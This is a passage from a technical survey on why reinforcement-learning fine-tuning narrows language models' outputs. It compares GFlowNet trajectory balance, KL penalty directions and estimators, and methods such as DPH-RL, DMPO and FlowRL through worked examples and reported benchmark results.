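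Samples from outside the policy matter because the loss on the policy's own samples can be zero even after a complete collapse. Suppose A, B and C are all correct and the true Z is 3, but the policy always answers A and has learned Z = 1. With R(A) = 1, the loss is (log 1 + log 1 − log 1)² = 0. Only a sample of B or C reveals the error. Proportional sampling is therefore guaranteed only if training samples can include every possible output.

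The source of the samples also affects how fast rare answers recover. This example uses the target in the first row of the table, starts from the reference model, and estimates log Z by the average over the samples. If the samples come from the policy, the four logits change at average rates of 0.56, 0.19, 0.15 and −0.90 on the first step, so the logit of A, already the most likely answer, rises fastest. If all four answers are sampled equally often, the rates are −0.07, 0.51, 0.61 and −1.05, so A's logit falls, and those of B and C rise three to four times as fast as they do with samples from the policy.

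The effect is also clear for the target that includes the reference model. With the policy's own samples, the first step changes the logits in the same proportions as plain reward maximisation, so A's lead over B grows at first. The reference term only later brings the ratio back toward ten to one. With equal sampling, the logits of A, B and C rise by the same amount at every step, so the ratio stays at ten. Off-policy samples can therefore prevent the overshoot that Sinha and colleagues describe, even though the target is unchanged.

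Replayed answers are also less likely to dominate the model's output than in supervised fine-tuning. Cross-entropy training on a stored copy of C keeps raising its probability toward 1, whereas trajectory balance raises it only to R(C)/Z and lowers it if it goes higher, provided the estimate of Z is accurate.

*GFlowNets and variational inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) tested the advantage on a problem small enough to solve exactly. The model learned a distribution over causal graphs with three, four or five variables, given 100 observations. Five variables allow about 29,000 graphs. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the correct distribution, which is zero for a perfect match.

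| Loss and source of samples | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, own samples | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, own samples | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy with importance weights | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

When trained on its own samples, trajectory balance did about as well as reverse KL. Adding exploratory samples made it at least hundreds of times more accurate, but made reverse KL worse on the two larger problems. On molecules, off-policy trajectory balance fitted the rewards best and off-policy reverse KL did poorly. These results strongly support off-policy training, but they come from small networks and short trajectories. There are far more possible texts of several hundred tokens than any store of samples can cover.

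Hu and colleagues train language models on a mix of samples from the policy, a copy of it at a different temperature, and a buffer of past samples. Bartoldson and colleagues separate generation from training, so that most processors generate answers for a shared buffer while one trains the model on them. Training took at most a quarter as long as with methods that wait for fresh samples. Each batch combines recent answers with answers chosen from the buffer by reward, because training only on high-reward answers could itself cause collapse.

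A fixed dataset can replace sampling altogether. Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim (2024), in *GDPO*, trained models of up to 2.7 billion parameters on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using a step-by-step GFlowNet loss called detailed balance. On a dialogue task, GDPO's embedding diversity was 69.0, compared with 35.3 for DPO. GPT-4 preferred GDPO's answers to the reference answers 43.7% of the time, with a standard error of 9 points, and preferred DPO's 51.8% of the time. Raising DPO's temperature to 1.5 increased its diversity only to 50.8 and reduced its win rate to 20.6%. On summaries, however, GDPO did worse than the baselines. Each pair contains only two answers, and the dataset does not directly constrain the rest, so part of the added variety may be answers that nobody would want.

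### The equivalence with regularised reinforcement learning

A common objection is that GFlowNets are an existing form of reinforcement learning under another name. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning maximises reward plus the policy's entropy. If the reward is log R(y) and the entropy has weight 1, the objective for text is

Σ π(y) [log R(y) − log π(y)] = log Z − KL(π ‖ R/Z)

The entropy-regularised objective is highest when π equals R/Z, which is also the solution of trajectory balance. Bengio and colleagues already knew this for objects with a single trajectory. For molecules, the entropy term favours objects with many trajectories, so for some years researchers believed that the equivalence failed for molecules.

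Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, showed how to restore sampling in proportion to reward by adding log P_B, the logarithm of the backward policy's probability, to the reward at every step. In the three-molecule example, each of the two trajectories to the shared molecule then gets an extra reward of log ½. Their combined weight is ½ + ½ = 1, the same as for each of the other two molecules. The correction would also have removed the entropy bonus's bias toward the goal with 35 paths in the grid of Sinha and colleagues.

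This weakens the early comparisons with reinforcement learning. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that the PPO baseline used by Bengio and colleagues had a smaller entropy weight and no correction for multiple trajectories, so it was trained toward a different distribution. With the right rewards, a standard reinforcement learning method based on estimated action values converged faster on test grids than GFlowNets with the same fixed backward policy. It also found a larger number of distinct good molecules than training with the GFlowNet losses did.

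Deleu and colleagues then proved that trajectory balance is the same loss, up to a constant factor, as path consistency learning, which reinforcement learning researchers had published in 2017. They measured how well each method's probabilities correlated with the rewards on six sets of evolutionary trees, and the two methods never differed by more than 0.04. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) also links GFlowNets to reinforcement learning that has no entropy term.

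For a policy trained on its own samples, the equivalence extends to the gradient. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Treating the samples as fixed, the average gradient of the trajectory balance loss is

2 Σ π(y) [log Z + log π(y) − log R(y)] ∇log π(y)

The gradient of KL(π ‖ R/Z) is

Σ π(y) [log Z + log π(y) − log R(y)] ∇log π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇log π(y)

The last sum equals Σ ∇π(y), which is the gradient of 1 and therefore zero, so the first gradient is exactly twice the second. An error in log Z does not change the average gradient, because it multiplies the same zero sum, but a good estimate reduces noise. Whitammer and colleagues derived this in the paper that introduced trajectory balance.

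Setting R(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) turns a step down this loss into a step up

(2/β) × [J(π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)]

which is the regularised objective of the previous section. Each sample's weight is proportional to r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β log Z, so β log Z acts as the baseline that a policy gradient subtracts from the reward. If the average over a group of samples supplies Z, the result is close to GRPO with the KL penalty inside the reward and without clipping or division by the standard deviation.

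The objection is therefore correct for text when a GFlowNet uses a reference model and learns from its own samples. It then has the same target as regularised reward maximisation and, on average, follows the same path to it, including the early advantage for common answers. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) uses this equivalence to train GFlowNets with a policy gradient and a learned value function.

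Defenders can still point out that the squared loss accepts off-policy samples without importance weights, and that the user can choose a reward that excludes the reference model's probabilities. Path consistency learning also has the first advantage, and an entropy bonus can provide the second. A comparison between a GFlowNet and PPO can therefore show which difference produced the result only if both have the same target or the same source of samples.

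### Mediocre outputs and sharpening

Proportional sampling can give most of its probability to poor outputs if there are enough of them. Suppose 10 outputs have a reward of 1 and 10,000 have a reward of 0.01. The good outputs have a total reward of 10 and the poor ones 100, so only 9% of samples are good and the expected reward is 0.10, compared with 1 for a reward maximiser.

The usual remedy is to raise the reward to a power k. With k = 2, the poor outputs have a total weight of 1 instead of 100, and 91% of samples are good. With k = 3, the figure is 99.9%. Bengio and colleagues used a power of 4 on molecules, which shifted the samples toward higher rewards. Whitammer and colleagues tried powers from 4 to 16 in their trajectory balance experiments. If the reward has the form exp(r/β), lowering β has the same effect.

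The power k must grow with the length of the object, because the number of poor outputs grows faster than the number of good ones. For example, an object built in 200 steps with two choices at each has about 10⁶⁰ possible forms. If one of them earns a reward of 1 and every other earns 0.01, the good one gets half the probability only when k reaches about 30. At that power, another object with a reward of 0.9 would be 24 times less likely than the one with a reward of 1. A power high enough to suppress the mediocre outputs therefore also concentrates the policy on the very best, and small differences in reward again decide which good outputs the policy produces.

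Including the reference model eases this problem because the weight of the poor outputs then depends on their total probability under the reference model, not on how many there are. In the four-answer example, a β of 0.2 is enough to reduce D to 0.3%. This is the stronger argument for the second target, but it holds only if the reference model already gives good outputs a reasonable share of the probability.

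*QGFN* (2024) notes that sharpening with a high power also makes training numerically unstable and discourages exploration of outputs with middling rewards, which may lead to better ones. The paper instead trains an ordinary value function alongside the GFlowNet and uses it to make sampling greedier.

GFlowNets can also produce too few of the best objects because they are trained on too few trajectories, according to *Pessimistic Backward Policy for GFlowNets* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2024). Suppose 35 trajectories lead to an excellent molecule, the backward policy splits its reward evenly among them, and training has included only 5. The loss on those 5 is zero when together they carry a seventh of the reward, and nothing ensures that the other 30 carry the rest. The remedy is a backward policy that assigns as much of the reward as possible to trajectories included in training. Left-to-right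 text generation avoids this problem because each text has only one trajectory.

### When the reward is wrong

Bengio and colleagues see an imperfect reward as a reason to want diversity, even though sampling in proportion to a flawed reward reproduces its flaws. Suppose a predictor gives ten kinds of molecule the same top score, but only three of them work. A policy that collapses onto one kind at random has a 30% chance of picking one that works. Ten independent draws from a policy that samples all ten kinds equally have a 97% chance of including at least one that works. The average share of working molecules is 30% in both cases, so the benefit depends on a later test that can pick out the ones that work, and someone who uses a single answer directly gains nothing.

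Bengio and colleagues simulated such a process with molecules. In each round, the model proposed 200 candidates, a docking program scored them, and the scores improved the predictor for the next round. The GFlowNet found better molecules than MARS or random selection, and its best candidates were less similar to each other (0.54, compared with 0.64 for MARS). PPO training failed on this task, so the experiment does not compare the GFlowNet with reward maximisation.

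The argument assumes that overrated outputs do not greatly outnumber good ones. They might when the outputs are text, since a learned reward model can overrate many kinds of text. If 1,000 strange texts get the same reward as 10 good ones, a proportional sampler without a reference model produces strange texts about 99% of the time. A reward maximiser that starts from a sensible model might never sample the strange texts.

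A reference model helps as long as the error in the reward is small compared with β. Suppose strange texts have a total reference probability of one in a million and good ones 10%. With equal rewards, the good texts are 100,000 times as likely as the strange ones under the target. If the reward model overrates the strange texts by 0.5 and β is 0.04, their weight rises by a factor of exp(12.5), about 268,000, and they become 2.7 times as likely as the good ones. Regularised reward maximisation has the same target, but a policy learning from its own samples would rarely come across such texts. A replay buffer that favours high rewards lets a GFlowNet recover rare good answers, but it would also replay the first strange text it received, which can spread the error.

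## Whether the direction of the divergence matters

Many papers blame mode collapse on the direction of the KL divergence. On this view, minimizing reverse KL makes the policy settle on one mode of the target (mode-seeking), while minimizing forward KL makes it spread over all of them (mass-covering). *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls reverse KL a primary cause of lost diversity in training with verifiable rewards, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes GRPO's collapse to reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues argue instead that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the KL regularization, the rewards and the reference model.

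### One bell curve and two peaks

The belief comes from fitting a simple distribution to a more complicated one. Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two bell curves, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Fitted distribution | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| One bell curve, mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 0.69 | 8.31 |
| One bell curve, mean 0, standard deviation 3.16 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
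| Two bell curves, identical to the target | 0 | 0 |

If the target has two peaks and the model can only be a single bell curve, reverse KL favours a narrow curve over one peak, because nearly all of its samples fall where the target is high. Forward KL favours a wide curve that covers both peaks, because the narrow one gives almost no probability to half of the target's samples. But the wide curve also puts 25% of its probability within 1 of the midpoint between the peaks, where the target has only 2%.

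The reply from GX-Chen and colleagues rests mainly on the last row of the table, where a model flexible enough to match the target has zero divergence in both directions. When they fitted a distribution with a separate probability for each point, both directions recovered all the peaks. Language models are far closer to this kind of flexible model than to a single bell curve. The supervised results also contradict the simple view that forward KL preserves more variety, since GEM, which minimises reverse KL with an entropy bonus, kept more variety than cross-entropy, which minimises forward KL.

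This reply concerns a policy that has finished training, but the direction can still affect how fast training gets there. Suppose the target gives A, B and C one third each, and the policy gives A 0.998 and the other two 0.001 each. With one logit per answer, gradient descent raises B's logit at a rate of 0.33 on forward KL but only 0.007 on reverse KL, because reverse KL weights each answer by its probability under the policy. Forward KL would therefore recover a nearly lost mode much faster, but its gradient requires samples from the target, which are hard to get when the target depends on a reward. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that training on filtered successes, as STaR does, can be seen as an approximation.

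### The target of a forward KL penalty

A simpler change is to keep maximising reward and reverse only the penalty:

J(π) − β KL(π₀ ‖ π)

At the optimum, a small increase in any answer's probability must change this objective by the same amount, Λ. That gives r(y) + β π₀(y)/π(y) = Λ, so the target is

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

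Training on this objective does not follow a forward KL gradient. The objective's derivative with respect to π(y) is r(y) + β π₀(y)/π(y), while the derivative of −KL(h ‖ π) for a fixed target h is h(y)/π(y). For the two to be equal, h(y) would have to be r(y)π(y) + β π₀(y), which changes with the policy. The reward term also averages over the policy's own samples, so the mass-covering argument does not apply here.

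Answers with equal rewards have equal denominators, so they keep the proportions they have under the reference model, as they do with a reverse KL penalty. The two targets differ when the rewards differ, and the table shows both for the four-answer example with B's reward raised to 1.01.

| β | Penalty | A | B | C | D | Distinct correct answers in ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Reverse | 0.849 | 0.094 | 0.057 | 0.000 | 2.07 |
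| 0.1 | Forward | 0.822 | 0.095 | 0.055 | 0.028 | 2.06 |
| 0.01 | Reverse | 0.747 | 0.203 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | Forward | 0.527 | 0.435 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 2.30 |
| 0.001 | Reverse | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | Forward | 0.060 | 0.936 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 1.50 |

At the two larger values of β, coverage is nearly the same in both directions. At 0.001, the forward penalty preserves more coverage because the probability of a slightly worse answer falls roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. Even so, answers with rewards at least 0.1 below the best together get less than β/0.1 of the probability, or 1% here. The forward penalty also leaves more probability on wrong answers, with D at 2.8% when β is 0.1.

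GX-Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their toy policy with 100 tokens. With either penalty, the policy covered both groups of good tokens at some values of β and only one group at others. When they trained a language model to answer 1 or 2, switching the direction of the penalty did not remove the need for MARA, their reward correction. In the chat experiment, however, MARA produced more distinct answers with a forward KL penalty than with a reverse one, though the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors.

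### Rehearsing old answers

The main evidence for changing the direction comes from *The Choice of Divergence*. Its method, DPH-RL, first has the original model attempt every training question eight times. Questions it nearly always gets right go into a separate set, each with a stored correct answer. Training maximises reward on the remaining questions with no KL penalty, while the separate set has only a divergence penalty computed on the stored answers. This penalty is either forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the policy and the reference model from their midpoint.

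Li, Zhou and their team used the Bird dataset to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, then tested it on Bird, on a second query dataset called Spider, and on mathematics. In the table, "one answer" means the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. The mathematics column averages pass@k over six benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with looser clipping, and neither baseline had a KL penalty.

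| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

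Models trained with DPH-RL lost much less performance on Spider and mathematics than the baselines did. On Bird, forward KL was no better than reverse KL at pass@16, and every trained model in the table did worse than the original model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on mathematics problems, average pass@k was 67.7 with GRPO, 68.0 with reverse KL, 70.4 with forward KL and 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon.

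A smaller experiment measures coverage more directly. The team built a model that wrote queries in five styles, then sampled 32 answers to each question after training. GRPO with a reverse KL penalty left most outputs in a single style, while forward KL preserved considerably more styles. If the styles were about equally accurate, the reverse KL target would have kept them all in their original proportions. In that case, the collapse would come from training dynamics that the penalty was too weak to correct, as in the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe.

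These comparisons change more than the direction of the KL divergence. Minimising forward KL on stored answers is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, which Li, Zhou and colleagues describe as a form of experience replay. The reverse KL baseline had no stored answers and was still trained for reward on the questions that DPH-RL set aside.

The paper also tested a family of divergences that runs from reverse KL (α = 0) to forward KL (α = 1), using the same stored answers and the same coefficient of 0.01. As α increased from 0.2 to 0.5, 0.8 and 1, pass@16 rose from 69.1 to 69.8, 70.4 and 71.6 on Bird, and from 80.1 to 82.5, 83.6 and 85.7 on Spider. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that direction matters, because it holds the rehearsal data fixed.

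However, the strength of the penalty still varied. When the policy gives a stored answer a tenth of its original probability, the forward KL loss pushes that probability back up 3.4 times as hard as the loss with α = 0.2. Changing the strength alone has effects of similar size. Raising the coefficient of the Jensen–Shannon penalty from 0.01 to 0.2 increased pass@16 from 68.1 to 72.4 on Bird and from 80.8 to 84.1 on Spider.

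The choice of stored data also matters. When the team kept the Jensen–Shannon penalty but used every question for both reward and rehearsal, pass@16 reached 76.6 on Bird and 90.3 on Spider, while single-answer accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4. The 4.2-point gain in pass@16 on Bird is much larger than the difference between reverse KL and either version of DPH-RL in the main table.

### Matching rewards within a group

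*Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that GRPO implicitly minimises reverse KL to a target proportional to exp(r/α) as the temperature α goes to zero. In that limit, the target puts all its probability on the highest-reward outputs. If a single output has the highest reward, forward KL to the same target has the same optimum, so the argument shows that the target is narrow, but not that reverse KL is the wrong direction.

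The paper's method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), adds a second loss to GRPO. For each group of sampled answers, it computes a target p and a score q based on the policy:

pᵢ ∝ exp(rᵢ/α)

qᵢ ∝ exp(average log-probability per token of answer i)

Both sum to 1 within the group, and the loss is the mean squared difference between them. The paper calls this an approximation to forward KL and uses squared error instead because its gradient stays bounded.

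The tests used ten NP-hard optimisation tasks, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. Each answer received a quality ratio, which is its value relative to a solution from a standard heuristic, or 0 if the answer was invalid. DMPO scored 43.9% on the text version and 43.1% on a version with images, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. The quality ratio does not measure diversity, so a policy that always gave the same excellent route would score higher than one that gave ten different good ones.

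Li, Li and their team also tested the models with 16 attempts at each problem. DMPO's quality ratio reached 58.3% on the image version, compared with 51.9% for GRPO. They interpret GRPO's lower ratio as a sign of collapse. But GRPO's rate of valid answers rose from 54.7% with one attempt to 96.0% with 16, so it could not have been repeating one answer to each problem. DMPO also had lower entropy than GRPO during training, which the team interprets as "structured diversity" without counting distinct solutions.

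Another reason for doubt is that the loss is averaged over tokens. For answers of n tokens, a policy with zero matching loss therefore samples in proportion to exp(nr/α), not exp(r/α) as the paper states. With the paper's α of 1/15 and answers of 400 tokens, a reward difference of 0.001 would make one answer about 400 times as likely as another. Training is unlikely to reach such an extreme target, but the loss pushes the policy towards it, which may help explain the low entropy.

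DMPO also can't cover modes it never samples, because the target includes only answers in the current group. In the four-answer example, C is missing from 72% of groups of eight, the size used in the experiments. Li, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't recover the best solution when no valid answer appears in the group, and they suggest replaying old samples.

It is also unclear whether the gain comes from a mass-covering divergence. Replacing squared error with Jensen–Shannon divergence on the image version gave a quality ratio of 38.6%, almost the same as GRPO's.

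### A result in favour of reverse KL

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of what the common belief predicts. Its method, FRPO, computes the reward advantage as GRPO does, then subtracts a penalty from each token's advantage. The penalty includes the divergence at all later tokens, because an early token affects everything the model writes after it.

The paper compared forward and reverse KL by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics. With one common way of estimating the divergence, reverse KL had the higher pass@16 on five of six benchmarks, including 84.8% against 75.6% on MATH500. Forward KL was higher only on AIME 2025, at 18.9% against 11.8%. The paper suggests that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

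The result is notable, because pass@16 should reward coverage, but fragile. Subtracting a baseline from the penalty, which was meant to keep it from always pushing the same way, lowered reverse KL's score on MATH500 from 84.8% to 68.3%, and forward KL then did better. Changing how the penalty was estimated therefore had a larger effect than changing the direction of the divergence.

### Estimates with the wrong gradient

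Training code can't compute the divergence over all possible texts, so it uses an estimate based on texts sampled from the policy. Three estimates of reverse KL are common, known as k1, k2 and k3. Both k1 and k3 are correct on average, but Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that this does not guarantee the correct gradient.

| Estimate | Formula | Average gradient when used as a loss |
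|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log w | Zero |
| k2 | ½ (log w)² | Gradient of reverse KL |
| k3 | w − 1 − log w | Gradient of forward KL |

Changing the policy alters the divergence in two ways, by changing the value computed for each sample and by changing which samples appear. Automatic differentiation of a loss captures only the first. For k1, the resulting gradient is the average of ∇log π(y), which is always zero, so the penalty adds noise but does not, on average, pull the policy toward π₀. For k3, the gradient is the average of (1 − w)∇log π(y), where w = π₀(y)/π(y). The ∇log π(y) term again averages to zero, and the term with w averages to −Σ π₀(y)∇log π(y), which is the gradient of forward KL.

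GRPO uses k3 as a loss, so its penalty has the gradient of forward KL at each token, although most papers describe it as reverse KL. In a small experiment, Tang and Munos found that a policy trained this way converged to the forward KL target, β π₀/(Λ − r), instead of the reverse KL target.

The penalty only partly matches forward KL over whole texts. It applies only at prefixes the policy generates, so it does nothing to preserve the continuations of prefixes the policy no longer generates. A per-token loss also omits each token's effect on later tokens, which FRPO corrects for.

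These errors make it hard to say what earlier comparisons tested. *The Choice of Divergence* describes its reverse KL baseline as consistent with the standard GRPO implementation. If the baseline uses k3 as a loss, the paper compared two forward KL penalties, one on fresh samples and one on stored correct answers. For the same reason, the collapse of models trained with GRPO's usual penalty is poor evidence against reverse KL.

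In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the penalties by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, with β between 0.05 and 1. Models trained with k1 subtracted from the reward, which gives the correct reverse KL gradient for whole texts, were more accurate than models trained with k3 as a loss. At a β of 0.05, Qwen's average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. Llama's gains were 16% and 4%.

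Shah and colleagues used no stored answers in their comparison, and reverse KL did better outside the training domain, the opposite of the result in *The Choice of Divergence*. This suggests that rehearsal protected the older skills in that paper more than the direction of the divergence did. However, Shah and colleagues measured average accuracy over 32 samples, not coverage. Their two penalties also differ in whether they account for later tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of direction.

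### An experiment that would separate the causes

A controlled test would compare divergences from the α family in *The Choice of Divergence*, including pure reverse KL. Every run would use the same questions for reward and the same stored answers for the penalty. Because the same coefficient can penalize more strongly at one α than at another, the experimenters would try a range of coefficients for each α and compare runs with the same single-answer accuracy. If direction itself matters, the runs closer to forward KL should still cover more modes.

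A second set of runs would replace the stored correct answers with fresh, unfiltered samples. Forward KL would use samples from the reference model, and reverse KL would use samples from the policy. Both would use the correct gradient for whole texts. Adding supervised training on the stored answers to the reverse KL runs would show how much rehearsal contributes. The experimenters could check the gradients beforehand on a model small enough for them to enumerate every output.

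The tasks should have several correct answers that a program can list, so that the experiment can measure recovery rate as well as accuracy or pass@k. When correct answers have equal rewards, the targets of both penalties keep the reference model's proportions among those answers. A lasting advantage for forward KL at matched strength would therefore suggest an effect of training dynamics, such as faster recovery of rare answers, and should shrink as training approaches the optimum.

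## Whether proportional samplers cover more in large language models

GFlowNets can recover many modes on small problems. But language models write answers thousands of tokens long, and a policy that learns from its own samples can drop modes while its loss stays low. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapted trajectory balance to long answers and reported higher accuracy and more varied solutions than PPO and GRPO. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research followed with GFlowRL, which they used to train models of up to 235 billion parameters. Both teams attribute their gains to covering more ways of solving a problem, but their evidence for higher accuracy is much stronger than for better coverage.

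### How FlowRL changes trajectory balance

FlowRL appeared in September 2025 and then at ICLR 2026. Its loss for an answer y is

L(y) = w × (log Z(x) + (1/n) log [π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] − r̂(x, y)/β)²

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and r̂ is the reward normalised within the group, as in GRPO. Zhu and colleagues set β to 1/15.

A small neural network, which starts with random weights, computes the log of the partition function, log Z. Its input is the average of the language model's internal representations of the prompt, so each prompt has its own value of log Z. Without the factor 1/n, the gradient can grow with the length of the answer and make training unstable, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens.

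The factor w is an importance weight, limited to a range around 1, for samples from a slightly older copy of the policy. Without it, the average accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, below both PPO and GRPO. This result raises doubts about the usual argument for GFlowNets, that trajectory balance should be able to use off-policy samples without such weights.

Although Zhu and colleagues first describe the target as proportional to exp(r/β), their loss includes the reference model. Correct answers of equal length would therefore keep their relative probabilities from the reference model.

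### Accuracy and judged diversity

The team trained Qwen2.5 models for mathematics and, for programming, a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It used groups of eight answers in training. The table's mathematics columns give average accuracy on six benchmarks. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and the Codeforces rating measures skill in programming contests. The diversity scores come from the team's ICLR presentation, for which GPT-4o-mini rated the diversity of 16 solutions to each AIME competition problem on a scale from 1 to 5.

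| Training | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 32B | LiveCodeBench, average | LiveCodeBench, pass@16 | Codeforces | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 49.5 | 887 | – |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 | 35.1 | 54.5 | 1403 | 1.31 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 32.8 | 52.3 | 1314 | 1.23 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 56.3 | 1549 | 2.28 |

A policy with one reliable method for each problem would score perfectly, so higher accuracy is not evidence of coverage. FlowRL's gains are also uneven. On AMC 2023, one of the six mathematics benchmarks, the 7B model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. At 32B, GRPO lowered accuracy on Minerva from 27.0% to 19.0%, which suggests that the GRPO baseline had poor settings.

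Pass@16 is a better measure of coverage, but it shows no particular advantage for FlowRL. On LiveCodeBench, pass@16 exceeded average accuracy by 18.8 points with FlowRL, 19.4 with PPO and 19.6 with GRPO, so extra attempts helped FlowRL no more than the other methods. The gap was also 18.8 points for the untrained model, so this comparison may not be very sensitive to differences in coverage.

Sensitivity to temperature is another indirect sign of diversity, because temperature has little effect on a policy that already puts most of its probability on one continuation. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered average accuracy on mathematics by 4.8 points for the untrained 7B model, 0.8 for FlowRL and 0.3 for GRPO. By this measure, FlowRL was much closer to GRPO than to the untrained model.

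The diversity scores are Zhu and colleagues' most direct evidence. They told the judge to give a score of 1 when at least 14 of the 16 solutions used essentially the same approach, and a score of 2 when 11 to 13 did. FlowRL's average of 2.28 is clearly higher than the other methods' scores, but it still means that one approach usually dominated.

The judge also rated approaches whether or not they led to a correct answer. FlowRL's accuracy on the two AIME sets was 15% and 11% at 7B, and 24% and 22% at 32B, so more than three quarters of its attempts were wrong at either size. The scores do not separate variety among correct solutions from variety among wrong ones, which is not mode coverage.

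Zhu and colleagues also compare two solutions to one AIME problem. The GRPO model applied the same inequality three times and failed, while the FlowRL model tried a different assumption and succeeded. The GRPO model repeated itself within a single answer, which a policy can do even when its answers differ greatly from each other.

### What length normalisation does

Dividing the log-probabilities by length makes FlowRL more similar to GRPO than its loss suggests. A gradient step changes the log-probability of a sampled answer in proportion to

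(w/n) × (r̂/β − log Z − (1/n) log [π/π₀])

Without clipping or a KL penalty, the corresponding factor in GRPO is r̂/n. If half the answers in a group are correct, r̂/β is 15 for a correct answer and −15 for a wrong one. The last term, which is the only one that pulls the policy back toward the reference model's proportions, is much smaller. It is only 0.02 for a 1,000-token answer that has become e²⁰ (almost 500 million) times as likely as it was under the reference model.

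On GRPO's scale, FlowRL's KL strength is β/n, or about 0.00007 for a 1,000-token answer. A GRPO penalty with β = 0.001 would be roughly 15 times as strong, and even that is too weak to stop common answers from gaining probability over rarer ones in a normal training run. Zhu and colleagues used a training library's standard recipes for their baselines, so the effective KL strength probably differed between methods. But FlowRL's pull toward the reference model is too weak to explain its higher diversity scores.

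Clipping is a more plausible explanation. With the usual 20% limit in PPO and GRPO, a token at 1% probability can rise only to about 1.2% before its gradient becomes zero, while a token at 90% can never reach the limit. FlowRL limits the weight w but never sets the gradient to zero, which may help rare tokens. These experiments did not separate the effect of clipping from that of FlowRL's other changes.

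Length normalisation also changes the target. Setting the loss to zero gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(n(r̂/β − log Z))

so the factor that multiplies an answer's reference probability depends on its length. Suppose the reference model gives correct answers a total probability of 1%, split equally between short answers and answers twice as long. The longer ones would get 93% of the probability under the target. If they were only 10% longer, they would still get 61%. Liu and colleagues derive the same dependence for GFlowRL but consider the distortion mild, because answers to the same prompt usually have similar lengths. The calculation suggests that it can be large on hard prompts, although a run of a few hundred steps may stop well short of this target.

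### Replacing the learned partition function

Liu and colleagues doubted that a randomly initialised network could learn log Z in a few hundred steps, so they replaced its output with random numbers with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The 7B model's average accuracy was 36.19% with the random numbers and 35.63% with the learned function, so the network seemed to contribute nothing. But in the 32B model, the random numbers lowered accuracy from 48.39% to 44.73%.

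The 7B result is less surprising than it looks because, for a policy trained on its own samples, an error in log Z does not change the average gradient of trajectory balance. This also holds with length normalisation if all answers have the same length. The random numbers were also small compared with reward terms of around 15. The test therefore shows that training can tolerate a poor estimate of log Z, but not whether FlowRL matches its target.

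This result is hard to reconcile with another, in which replacing log Z with a constant gave an accuracy of 25.3%, barely above the untrained model's 23.0%. A constant should do about as well as random numbers centred on a similar value, so the runs may have differed in some other setting.

The evidence that FlowRL's training is unstable is clearer. In the FlowRL team's public training log, the size of the gradient exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps, whereas it averaged 0.24 for GRPO and 0.07 for GFlowRL. Training code usually scales down very large gradients, which may be why FlowRL still improved the model, but the direction of such a step can be mostly noise.

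Liu and colleagues also trained the methods on a synthetic target with three separate peaks in 100 dimensions. After 500 steps, GRPO had concentrated on one peak, while GFlowRL spread its samples over several. FlowRL failed to learn the target's shape rather than collapsing onto one mode. Its samples were nearly uniform, whether it used the learned partition function or random numbers in its place. After 100 steps, however, GRPO had matched the target best, so the ranking depends on when training stops.

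### Group estimates and clipping in GFlowRL

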